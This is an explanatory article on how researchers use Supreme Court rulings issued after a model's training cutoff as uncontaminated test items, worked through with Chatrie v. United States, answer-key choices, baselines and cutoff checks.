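# Constitutional rulings issued after a model's training cutoff as held-out test items

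## Why testers turn to rulings a model has not seen

A post-cutoff ruling is a court decision issued after an AI model's training data ends. To test a model with one, researchers describe the dispute, ask how the case comes out, and compare the model's answer with the court's decision. The model cannot have read the decision, so it cannot answer from memory, and the court has the authority to determine which answer is right. Most of these rulings come from the US Supreme Court, because its interpretations of the US Constitution bind every other court in the country.

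The people who build these tests want to know how language models handle constitutional questions. A model that helps a city draft an ordinance, for example, ought to notice if the ordinance would punish speech that the First Amendment protects. "Constitution" here means a country's fundamental law. (The AI developer Anthropic gives the same name to the document that describes the values it wants its Claude models to have, which is a different kind of text.)

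### Training, cutoffs and contamination

A language model learns by predicting text. The developer gathers a very large body of writing, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and adjusts the model over and over so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, write the quantity that training drives down as

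L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole text. L falls whenever the model gives more probability to the words that the text really contains. Nothing in the formula separates understanding a passage from storing it. If a thousand textbooks, news stories and later opinions repeat the outcome of a case, the model has a thousand occasions to lower L by storing that outcome.

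This first stage is pretraining. A second stage, post-training, turns the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes both stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model. It lists public text from the internet, private datasets and synthetic text generated by other models among the training data. The synthetic text matters for testing because a model can pick up an answer from text that another model wrote.

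At some point the developer stops adding text, and that date is the training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* specification page puts that model's cutoff at January 2026 and its release at June 9, 2026, so on its first day in public the model already lacked about five months of news, court decisions included. (The date at which a model's knowledge in fact runs out, its effective cutoff, can differ from the stated one.)

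Contamination is the presence of a test item or its answer in a model's training data. It inflates scores because a model can repeat a memorized solution without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. The standard example became OpenAI's GPT-4, which had a training cutoff of September 2021. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, recount that GPT-4 solved most problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces that predated its cutoff and failed on later ones.

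A drop like that could also mean that the later problems were harder. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) addressed this possibility in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from the mathematics site Project Euler, and recorded how difficult each one was for humans and how often its name appeared in public code on GitHub. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on problems with more mentions, but only when the problems predated the cutoff. Copies of the problems in the training data explain that pattern more easily than difficulty does.

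Testers cannot rely on developers to keep test questions out of training data. Every file in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, contains a marker string so that developers can filter it out, but Roberts and colleagues note that BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data. *Test of Time* (2025) points out that direct audits are hard because most developers of leading models do not publish their training data. Testers can instead compare a model's scores on material from before and after its training cutoff. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a sudden drop at the cutoff is strong evidence of contamination, but that the absence of a drop does not rule it out.

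### What models recall about decided cases

Legal test questions are prone to contamination because courts publish their opinions and lawyers often quote them, so a model may have seen the answers in training. If a tester asks whether a state may segregate its public schools by race, for example, any current model will answer no. The tester learns almost nothing from this, because *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) and its result appear in American history textbooks. A model could answer correctly by recalling the case, even if it could not apply the Equal Protection Clause to a new dispute.

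The best recent measurement of how much case law models retain uses a test set named CaseHOLD. American judges often follow a citation with a short parenthesis stating what the cited case held. CaseHOLD removes that parenthesis from a passage of a real opinion and offers five candidates to replace it: the true holding and four similarly worded holdings from other cases. Random guessing scores 20%.

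In *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), Demir ran ten models on 406 of these questions in several versions. Six were ordinary generative models. Four were decision models, a new type that is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In one version, the models saw only the case citation from the passage. In another, a language model had replaced every case name and citation with a plausible invented one.

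| Model | Type | Full passage | Names and citations replaced | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | decision | 90.1% | 89.4% | 71.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 86.2% | 84.0% | 63.1% |
| Jev | decision | 78.8% | 77.1% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 73.8% | 73.3% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | generative | 88.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | generative | 78.6% | 76.6% | 53.0% |
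| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 78.1% | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | generative | 77.6% | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Small | generative | 73.4% | 67.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | generative | 70.7% | 67.5% | 34.7% |

Given only a citation, the two strongest models chose the right holding more than 70% of the time. Some of those answers may be guesses, because a case's name and court can hint at its subject. But the wrong options are worded much like the right one, which limits how much a hint can help, and hints alone are unlikely to have raised a model's score from 20% to 74%.

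Replacing names, however, lowered the decision models' scores by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points and the generative models' by 2.0 to 5.7. Arvin (2025) had introduced this check in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* and found much the same with GPT-4o. Its macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers did not change. So models know a good deal of case law but do not always depend on that knowledge, and they can mostly work from the passage when it gives them enough information.

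This is partly reassuring, but Arvin's rewriting typically changed only about a tenth of the text, and a model that had stored the passage might recognize the rest. Demir accepts that such checks cannot show whether a model saw the passages in training. Evidence from other courts is similarly limited. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), a set of questions built from court registries, found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen, which limits how large the effect of memory could be but does not rule it out.

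The reassurance also applies poorly to constitutional law. In CaseHOLD the surrounding passage often reveals the answer, so a model may not need to remember the case. A constitutional test asks for the outcome, which a model would have memorized for a famous case. Changing the names would not help much either, because a dispute over a state's racially segregated schools is recognizable whatever the plaintiff's name.

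### Unseen, and with an answer nobody has to invent

Constitutional compliance means that a model's advice and actions stay within what a constitution allows. Testing it requires questions whose answers the model has not seen and which were settled by someone with the authority to do so. Old cases have authoritative answers, but the model has already seen them.

Testers could instead ask whether an invented statute is valid. The statute would be new to the model, but there would be no court ruling to check the answer against. Kapoor and colleagues point out that legal tasks involving judgment lack a single clear correct answer because reasonable people can disagree. A panel of law professors could vote on the answer, but the test would then measure agreement with those professors. Some invented statutes, such as a ban on criticizing the governor, do have a safe answer, but only because they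 are so similar to decided cases that a model can answer by matching them to those cases. Hypotheticals that are less like decided cases test reasoning more, but their correct answers are harder to establish.

A new Supreme Court ruling avoids this problem. Before the ruling, lower courts had often disagreed on the question, since such conflicts are one of the main reasons the Court takes a case. The ruling then gives the question an official answer that the tester did not make up. That answer is the law even if four Justices dissent and scholars attack it.

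Rulings also compare well with the usual remedies for contamination, several of which Al-Lawati and colleagues review. Keeping a test private stops leaks but makes it harder for others to verify the results. Regularly replacing the questions also works, but it takes a lot of effort and makes scores hard to compare over time. Using court rulings reduces the effort, because courts produce new disputes and answers anyway, but scores are still hard to compare over time.

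*Uncheatable Eval* (2026), however, concludes from earlier contamination studies that recent publication alone does not make a test set clean. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well AI tests measure what they intend to, recommends holding items back and also checking whether models have already seen the source material behind them, which is extensive for a court case.

### From the lower courts to the opinion

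A case has usually been in public view for years by the time the Supreme Court rules on it. It begins in a trial court and moves up to a federal court of appeals or a state's highest court, and anyone can read the opinions those courts issue. When lower courts disagree on a question, opinions on both sides exist before the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case about it.

The losing party then has 90 days to file a petition for a writ of certiorari, the formal request for review. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), the petition must open with the exact questions the party wants answered and include the lower-court opinions in an appendix. The opponent can file a brief against review. Four of the nine Justices must vote to take the case, and the Court publishes a list of orders showing which cases it has accepted and rejected.

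The parties then file briefs on the merits, arguing who should win. The petitioner has 45 days from the grant, the respondent has 30 days after that, and the petitioner has up to 30 more to reply. Outside groups can also file briefs as *amici curiae* ("friends of the court"), and must state on the cover which side they support, if any. The public can read all these filings as they come in. The Court ordinarily waits at least two weeks after the respondent's brief is due before it hears argument, so the hearing comes about three months after the grant at the earliest.

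Oral argument takes place between October and April. Each side normally gets half an hour, most of it spent answering the Justices' questions, according to the U.S. Courts explainer *Supreme Court Procedures*. The U.S. Supreme Court posts the official transcript on its *Argument Transcripts* page the same day, and the recording on its *Argument Audio* page. Oral argument is the first chance for outsiders to see what troubles the Justices about a case.

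After that, the Court adds little to the official record until it rules. Within days the Justices meet in private, without clerks or secretaries, and vote. In a sense the answer to the test question exists then, but only the nine Justices know it and it is not final. A Justice can still change sides while the drafts circulate, and U.S. Courts notes that on rare occasions a draft dissent has become the majority opinion. Some unanimous decisions come out as early as December, whereas a divisive case argued in October may stay undecided until the Court recesses in late June or early July. Journalists, law professors and forecasters meanwhile keep writing about the case.

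The Court announces its decision from the bench, and the clerk releases the opinion. Within minutes, the public can read the disposition (whether the lower court's judgment stands), the holding (the legal rule behind it), the vote and any dissents.

Claude Fable 5, for example, has a January 2026 cutoff. For a case argued in November 2025 and decided the following June, its training data could include the lower-court opinions, the petition, all the briefs, the argument transcript and two months of commentary on the argument, but not the ruling. The first difficulty with the method is therefore that a model may get the outcome right by using clues published before its cutoff, such as the Justices' questions.

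New constitutional rulings are also scarce. The Court decides only a few dozen argued cases a term, not all of them constitutional, and a score based on so few questions is noisy.

Each ruling is also useful as a test item for only a short time, because newer models train on later data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a ruling from December 2025 is a fair test for that model. Claude Fable 5's training data run into January 2026, so it may have seen the same ruling and could answer from memory.

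## Turning a ruling into a test question and an answer key

To turn a ruling into a test item, the tester has to choose a suitable case, decide how recent the model's information may be, describe the facts, word the question, take an answer key (the recorded correct response) from the ruling, and decide how to score the model's response. These choices can determine the result. Before the ruling in *Chatrie v. United States*, a dispute over phone location data, three AI products made the same prediction, which was right under one reasonable answer key and wrong under another.

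In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones near a certain place at a certain time. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first supplied anonymous records for 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The officers requested data covering a longer period for nine of them, then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

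Chatrie argued that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and asked the trial court to exclude the records. The court agreed that the warrant was unconstitutional but let the records in under the good-faith exception, a rule that allows evidence from a defective warrant if the police reasonably relied on it. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against him on the ground that there had been no search, because he had voluntarily shared his location with Google. The full Fourth Circuit then reheard the case and affirmed the trial court's decision in a single sentence, with its judges split 7–7 on whether there had been a search.

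### Choosing a case and fixing a date

The safest choice is a constitutional case that the Court decided after argument and with a full opinion. Other orders can simply repeat the answer from such a case. On June 30, 2026, one day after *Chatrie*, the Court threw out two more geofence decisions, from Texas's highest criminal court and the Eleventh Circuit, and told those courts to reconsider in light of the new ruling (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026). A test that included all three cases would count one answer three times.

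The Court sometimes dismisses a case without answering the question because it concludes that it should not have taken the case. Justice Samuel Alito, joined on this point by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that the Court should dismiss *Chatrie* this way, or else affirm because of good faith. Either way, the case would have had an outcome but no answer about the Fourth Amendment. Likewise, if eight Justices hear a case and split evenly, the lower court's judgment stands but sets no national precedent. A test of constitutional law has to leave such cases out, though a test of outcomes can include them.

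Some disputes have large constitutional stakes but are decided by interpreting a statute. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled 6–3 on February 20, 2026 that President Trump could not impose tariffs by claiming a national emergency (Popli, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*, 2026). The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and Kaufman welcomed the ruling as a rebuke of presidential overreach (*Supreme Court Strikes Down President Trump's Tariffs*, 2026). But the dispute was about what the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allowed. Trump had relied on that law, which Chung describes as meant for national emergencies (*US Supreme Court Rejects Trump's Global Tariffs*, 2026).

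A model could get *Learning Resources* right by reading the statute closely, without any view on how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress. Congress could also change the answer by passing a new law, within constitutional limits, but it could not undo *Chatrie* that way. The case is still usable if the question asks about the statute and the tester reports the result separately. If the tester files it under constitutional law because newspapers treated it as a clash over presidential power, the constitutional law score will partly measure statutory interpretation.

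After choosing the case, the tester sets the latest date of the information the model may use. Chatrie's lawyers filed their petition on July 28, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Chatrie v. United States* page. An item with that date would give the model the lower-court opinions and one side's argument. An item dated just after the hearing, on April 27, 2026, could add both sides' briefs and the transcript of the Justices' questions. Scores on the two items are not comparable because the model would have different information for predicting the same outcome. The date limits only the documents the tester supplies, so a model whose training data run later may know more than the item allows.

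### Facts written after the answer

The opinion itself is the easiest place to find a summary of the facts, but it is the worst source for a test question. Judges write that summary already knowing the outcome, and they select the details their reasoning needs.

A model that reads only Justice Elena Kagan's account of the facts in *Chatrie* also gets part of her argument. In the facts section, she wrote that Google repeatedly prompts people to turn on Location History, the service that logged the phones' positions. She added that Android users see a warning that their devices will not "work correctly" without it, and that the service then "tracks and tracks and tracks" the phone. She later used the same prompts and warnings to reject the government's argument that users share their location by choice. The Fourth Circuit panel, which ruled the other way, had described the same data as "voluntarily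 exposed to Google."

Research on other courts has the same weakness. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, collected 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 whether the state had violated the right. The facts came from the judgments, and the researchers acknowledge that these are the facts "as the Court sees them after hearing both parties." They also gave the model a list of the precedents the court had cited in its reasoning. The list was meant to help the model support its argument, but it also showed which earlier cases the court had found relevant.

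Even so, GPT-5.4 hardly did better than a fixed guess. The researchers report results for 22 of the cases, and a rule that always answers "violation" gets 17 of them right (77%). The model matched that under two sets of instructions and got one more case right under the third. Hindsight in the facts evidently did not give away every answer. It may still have helped, but the study cannot show how much because the model never saw a version of the facts written before the judgment.

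A cruder version of the problem is label leakage, where the answer appears in the text the model reads. One task in *Multi-Legal-Bench* asks models to identify the form of a Dutch court document from two options. A keyword search got 96% right, compared with 50% for always giving the same answer, because the name of the form tends to appear near the top of the document. Masking those words cut one model's accuracy from 100% to 52% but barely lowered Claude Sonnet 5's.

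The benchmark also includes a task closer to predicting a ruling. Models saw only the facts section of French decisions and chose among seven outcomes. Seven of the nine models scored between 30% and 41%, while always choosing the most common outcome scores 32%. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better on a measure that corrects for chance (0.31, against 0.15 to 0.25 for the seven, where 1 is perfect agreement). Predicting an outcome is harder than naming a document's form, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure leakage. But it suggests that a high score on court documents should be treated with suspicion until someone has checked how much the text reveals about the answer.

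A Supreme Court case produces many documents before the ruling, so the tester can fairly easily write the facts from the lower-court opinions and both sides' briefs, including the points each side stressed. A more careful tester could run the item twice, once with these facts and once with the opinion's version, to see whether the model's answers change.

### Wording the question

Chatrie asked the Court to decide whether the use of the geofence warrant had violated the Fourth Amendment and whether the courts should exclude the evidence. The Court agreed to hear only the first question. So the obvious test question is the one at the top of the case summary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization: did the execution of the geofence warrant violate the Fourth Amendment?

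The Court split that question in two and answered only the first part. The majority held that obtaining the location records was a search because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in them. But a search violates the Fourth Amendment only if it is unreasonable, and the majority left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether this warrant had made the search reasonable. So a tester who wrote a yes-or-no question in May would still have had no answer key in July.

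It is better to write the question before the ruling, in parts that follow the parties' arguments, and to offer "the Court does not decide this" as an answer to each part. If the tester wrote the *Chatrie* question after the ruling and asked only whether there was a search, the answer would be clear, but the wording would reveal which issue the Court found it necessary to decide, which nobody outside the Court knew beforehand. The parts for *Chatrie* would be whether there was a search, whether the warrant was valid at each of its three steps, and what should happen to the judgment below. A part on good faith would also be useful, because it would test whether the model notices that the Court had declined to consider that issue.

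### What to record as the answer

The disposition is the quickest answer key to extract, because it is two or three words at the end of the opinion. It also contains the least information about the law, so a model can predict a reversal for reasons every Justice would reject and still get full marks.

The U.S. Supreme Court's formal judgment in *Chatrie* states that the judgment below "is vacated" and sends the case back. Vacating a judgment cancels it and has the lower court decide again, possibly with the same result, whereas reversing it means deciding that the lower court reached the wrong result. Lawyers often blur the two. For example, the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) describes the ruling as "reversing" the Fourth Circuit. A tester can count both as a loss for the lower court, which is sensible if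 the question is who won, but has to decide this before seeing the model's answers.

Individual votes give the tester much more data than case outcomes do. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) counts 495 votes in the 56 signed decisions of OT2025. Scoring by vote also gives partial credit, so a model that gets eight Justices right scores higher than one that gets five. But as Feldman points out, a method can predict most of the votes and still miss the winner if its mistakes include Justices in the majority. In a 5–4 case, getting one of those Justices wrong is enough. Predicting the Justices' votes is also a different skill from applying the law.

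A vote key also depends on what the tester counts. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* had five votes, including her own. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it through property law, and three Justices dissented. The judgment was 6–3, but the Federalist Society's summary describes a "5-4 majority opinion." On the constitutional question, six Justices found a search and two did not. Thomas took no position because he joined only the part of Alito's dissent that said the Court should not have reached the issue.

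The holding, or legal rule, is closest to what a test of constitutional law is meant to measure. But someone has to write it down, and a slightly loose summary can be wrong. The description on the NPR story by Totenberg and Martin (2026), *Supreme Court restricts use of geofence warrants*, says that geofencing violates the ban on unreasonable searches. The Court left that question open, so a tester who took the answer key from this description would mark the correct answer wrong.

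Some rulings have no single holding to write down. The full Fourth Circuit's decision in *Chatrie* is an extreme example. Fourteen of the fifteen judges voted to affirm, but the one-sentence opinion gave no reason, and the judges explained themselves in nine separate opinions. When the Supreme Court splits like this, lawyers usually look for the narrowest ground among the Justices who supported the result, and they often disagree about what it is.

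An answer key that lists only a ruling's official ground can also be incomplete. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five Justices ruled against the police because they had physically trespassed on a car to track it by GPS. An overlapping group of five thought the tracking invaded the driver's privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court relied on the privacy view to protect a week of phone-company location records, and in *Chatrie* it relied on *Carpenter*. A tester whose key listed only the trespass would have penalized a model for giving the reason that mattered most later. When Justices split over the reasons for a ruling, the tester can accept any ground that enough of them supported, or use the case only to test the disposition.

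Grading holdings takes work too. If the model answers in its own words, a person or another model has to decide whether the rule it states matches the Court's. Multiple choice avoids this, but the tester has to write the wrong options. Earlier work by the *Multi-Legal-Bench* author found that models could answer legal multiple-choice exams from the options alone.

The most demanding answer key lists the steps in the court's reasoning. For *Chatrie*, the list might include the comparison with *Carpenter*, the greater precision of Google's records, the rejection of any exemption for short periods, and the finding that users do not truly share the data with Google. Raina and colleagues tried something similar for the European court. Three senior law students checked whether GPT-5.4's analysis contained each of the four steps the court normally takes in free-expression cases, and rated from 1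 to 5 how thoroughly it handled each step compared with the court.

Step-by-step instructions from a legal expert raised the students' average rating of the reasoning from 3.95 to 4.45, but correct predictions of the outcome fell from 18 of 22 to 17. Raina and colleagues also had three leading models do the same grading. The models were consistent but agreed only weakly with the students, so replacing the human graders would have changed what the test measured. Another drawback of a reasoning key is that it treats the majority's argument as the standard. A model that reproduced Barrett's view that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy would score badly, even though that view is competent legal reasoning.

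### The always-reverse baseline

A model can do well on dispositions without reading anything about the case. The Justices choose their own cases, and they have more reason to take one when they think the lower court got it wrong. Feldman puts the petitioner's historical success rate at 66% or more, and mentions the theory that Justices gain more by overturning a decision than by approving it. The always-reverse baseline is the score from predicting reversal every time. In a term with 41 reversals in 56 decisions, it would be 73%. A model with 42 correct answers would score 75%, which is one case better than the baseline.

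A baseline that always predicts a win for the petitioner can get its answer from the case name, because the petitioner, who lost in the lower court, is normally listed first. Removing the name does not help much if the facts include who won in the lower court. The tester therefore has to report the baseline's score next to the model's and grade both the same way. If "vacated" counts as a reversal for the model, it has to count as one for the baseline too.

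Scoring reversals and affirmances separately also exposes the always-reverse rule. In the 56-case example, the rule gets 100% on the 41 reversals and 0% on the 15 affirmances, an average of 50%. A model that has learned only that the Court tends to reverse will have similar scores, while one that can recognize when the lower court was right will do better on the affirmances.

If the model gives probabilities, the tester can use the Brier score, which is the average of

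(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the model gave to reversal and o is 1 if the Court reversed and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A model that gives reversal an 80% chance adds 0.04 when the Court reverses and 0.64 when it affirms. Suppose the Court reverses 66% of the time. Predicting reversal with complete certainty in every case then scores 0.34, but answering "66%" every time scores 0.22. The second figure is the one to beat, since it too requires no knowledge of the case.

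The program that compares answers with the key also needs checking. In an earlier release of *Multi-Legal-Bench*, the software marked answers wrong if they contained accented letters, which understated accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 percentage points. An equivalent mistake in a Supreme Court test would be a program that searches for "reverse" and rejects "vacate and remand."

### Three predictions of *Chatrie*

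*Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?*, published in National Law Review on June 17, 2026, tested three commercial products: Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis's Protégé. All three received the petition, each side's main brief, one volume of the case record and the transcript of the argument. A single prompt told each product to act as the Court, rely only on these documents, predict every Justice's vote with reasons, and draft an opinion. Each product ran once, and the testers did not reveal which result came from which product. Because the article appeared twelve days before the decision, the test was prospective, and the ruling could not have leaked into the answers.

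All three products predicted reversal. Here is how they score under different keys:

| Key | What the Court did | Products 1 and 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact disposition | Vacated and remanded | Reverse: wrong | Reverse: wrong |
| Did the lower court's judgment survive? | No | Right | Right |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 5–4: wrong | 7–2: wrong |
| Individual votes | Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented | 8 of 9 (missed Kavanaugh) | 8 of 9 (missed Barrett) |
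| Was there a search? | Yes | Right | Right |
| Was the warrant valid? | Left to the Fourth Circuit | Predicted a ruling against it: wrong | Predicted a ruling against it: wrong |

The strict reading in the first row is fair, because the prompt gave the products the option of naming a disposition other than affirming or reversing. Most testers would probably still prefer the second row. It gives three correct answers out of three, but the always-reverse baseline also gets this case right. National Law Review stressed that the products had predicted reversal even though fourteen of the fifteen Fourth Circuit judges had voted to affirm. That prediction is less impressive than it sounds, because the Court reviews lower-court rulings mostly to overturn them.

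The votes are more informative. Each product predicted eight of the nine votes correctly, while predicting that all nine Justices would side with Chatrie gets six right. Press reports after the argument had suggested that Chatrie would lose, so the predictions did not simply match the common view. All three products were right about the same seven Justices. Each put the other two, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, on the same side as each other, but they split, so each product got one of them wrong. Under an answer key copied from the Federalist Society's "5-4", the first two products would have had the right count, even though they had put Gorsuch in the five-Justice majority instead of Kavanaugh.

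The products did worse on the law. They predicted that the Court would object to the later steps of the warrant, where officers chose which users to look at more closely without going back to a judge. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made that argument in a concurrence that only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined. The majority decided only that there had been a search. The third product correctly predicted that Kavanaugh would vote for Chatrie, but it gave the missing judicial oversight as his reason, and he instead joined Kagan's opinion. The best match was Gorsuch, who all three products predicted would emphasize property rights. Under a reasoning key, the products would get credit for that and for little else in the predicted majority.

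The predictions mostly mentioned good faith as a reason for dissenters to affirm. Only the first product raised the possibility of sending the issue back to the lower court, and it attributed the idea to Jackson. The majority did send it back, in a footnote, for the Fourth Circuit to consider afresh. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception will apply, in which case the evidence against Chatrie will stay in despite his win in the Supreme Court. The prompt also called for confidence ratings, but only of high, medium or low, so the predictions have no Brier score.

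## Checking that the ruling is absent from the model

The three products predicted *Chatrie* before the ruling was issued. Most testers instead take a ruling that is already public and assume that a model with an earlier training cutoff has no access to the outcome. That assumption can fail if the training data run later than the stated date, the developer added newer text in post-training, or the model finds the ruling through a web search during the test.

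### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is a single date, but its training text comes from many sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's knowledge of a particular source extends to that date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version's text. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

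Three models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajamas had an effective cutoff of 2019, although its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to old text in new web crawls. A crawl from 2023 picks up many pages that still carry years-old versions of an article, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences, so the old versions can outnumber the new one.

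A model whose effective cutoff is earlier than its stated one may still have been trained on text about later rulings. RedPajamas was trained on the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, and a model can predict the 2019 wording best even if its training data includes text about a 2022 ruling. Excluding a website does not keep its text out of the training data either. The RefinedWeb dataset excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia text in it that came from other sites. The text of Supreme Court opinions is also copied across other sites.

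The Wikipedia method needs access to a model's probabilities, which limits it to open models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They tried to keep only questions that nobody could have answered before the event. They had another model grade each answer from 0 to 2, then looked for dates at which the tested model's average grade dropped.

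| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Dates of the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

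Asking the model for its cutoff does not work. The developers' dates were more reliable, and most of them were later than the last drop, which is the safer direction for a tester to err. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, a ruling from January 2022 would have looked like a fair test item even though the model still had some knowledge of that period.

The last drop in a model's average grade matters more than the first. Claude Sonnet 4's average, for example, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, and then to 0.05 in December 2024. A tester who took February 2023 as the cutoff would have treated almost two years of rulings as unseen, even though the model contained a good deal of information about that period.

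A model's answers can also fail to reveal information it learned in training. Pęzik and colleagues warn that developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if the training data run later. Other models give outdated answers. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which absorbed some local units into others. When the prompt gave no date, twelve of sixteen models gave only the old answer for the absorbed units at least 89% of the time. Most models that had learned about the reform would look outdated unless the question named it.

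The same could happen with a court ruling. A model trained on *Chatrie* might still describe the older law when asked whether the Fourth Amendment protects phone location data, because far more text describes the older law. A tester should also ask about the ruling by name, and about details that are hard to guess. If a model names Kagan as the author and Alito, Thomas and Barrett as the dissenters, the decision was very probably in its training data. Failure to name them does not show that the decision was absent, because the model may be declining to answer.

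### Newer text from later stages of training

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops in one model may reflect several training stages. Post-training can use newer text than pretraining. A person who writes a sample answer about police searches in July 2026 may well mention *Chatrie*, and so may a newer model that generates training text for an older one. The stated cutoff accounts for such text only if the developer included every training stage when setting it.

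Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" for its models. For Claude Fable 5, both are January 2026. Where they differ, the tester needs the training data cutoff, because the model may have read a little text from after its reliable knowledge cutoff.

A cutoff given only to the month can also leave it unclear whether a ruling came before or after it. Anthropic's overview of its current models lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and the Court decided *Chatrie* on June 29. The ruling is a fair test item if the training data stopped in the middle of the month, but perhaps not if they stopped at the end. This problem will recur because the Court issues many of its most divisive rulings in late June. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing forecasts on past events, treats the stated cutoff only as an "operational proxy"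 for what a model knows.

The release date is a firmer limit. If a tester downloaded an open model before the court issued the ruling, the file cannot contain the ruling. A model that runs on the developer's servers gives less assurance, because the developer can update it. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, applied this standard to a physics competition and warned of possible contamination because Google had released the model after the exam.

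The stricter rule leaves fewer cases to test with. The tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* came on February 20, 2026, after Claude Fable 5's stated cutoff but before its release on June 9. A tester can use that ruling only if they trust the stated cutoff, but can use *Chatrie* under either rule.

### What a date-limited search lets through

Many AI products search the web before they answer. A tester can turn search off, but the model then loses access to the filings and news reports that a lawyer would consult. Some testers therefore leave it on and restrict the results to pages published before the outcome.

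In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well such restrictions work. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, set Google's date filter to the day each question had opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page on how much information it contained from after that date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after the date limit, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Leakage was worse with DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55%.

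Some of these pages had an old date but new text, such as a missile database from 2017 whose owners had added launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with recent headlines in a sidebar, or pages that displayed the wrong date. In the least obvious leak, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there had not been one.

Court cases produce many pages like the missile database. A legal news site may create a page for a case when the petition arrives, then add each filing and finally the judgment at the same address. The page's original date would be earlier than the ruling, even though the page now contains the answer to the test item.

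El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster. On 93 questions, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.244 without search results and 0.242 with clean ones. Its score improved to 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer, so almost all the benefit of searching came from pages that the filter should have removed. The researchers had picked these questions because a search had found at least one page with the answer, so the improvement shows the effect of a leak when there is one, rather than the average effect on a test.

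Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked at how much leaked information influences a model's prediction. They split the model's explanation into single claims and found the earliest date on which each claim was public. To estimate a claim's influence, they reran the model with different subsets of the claims. Their leakage rate is

Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

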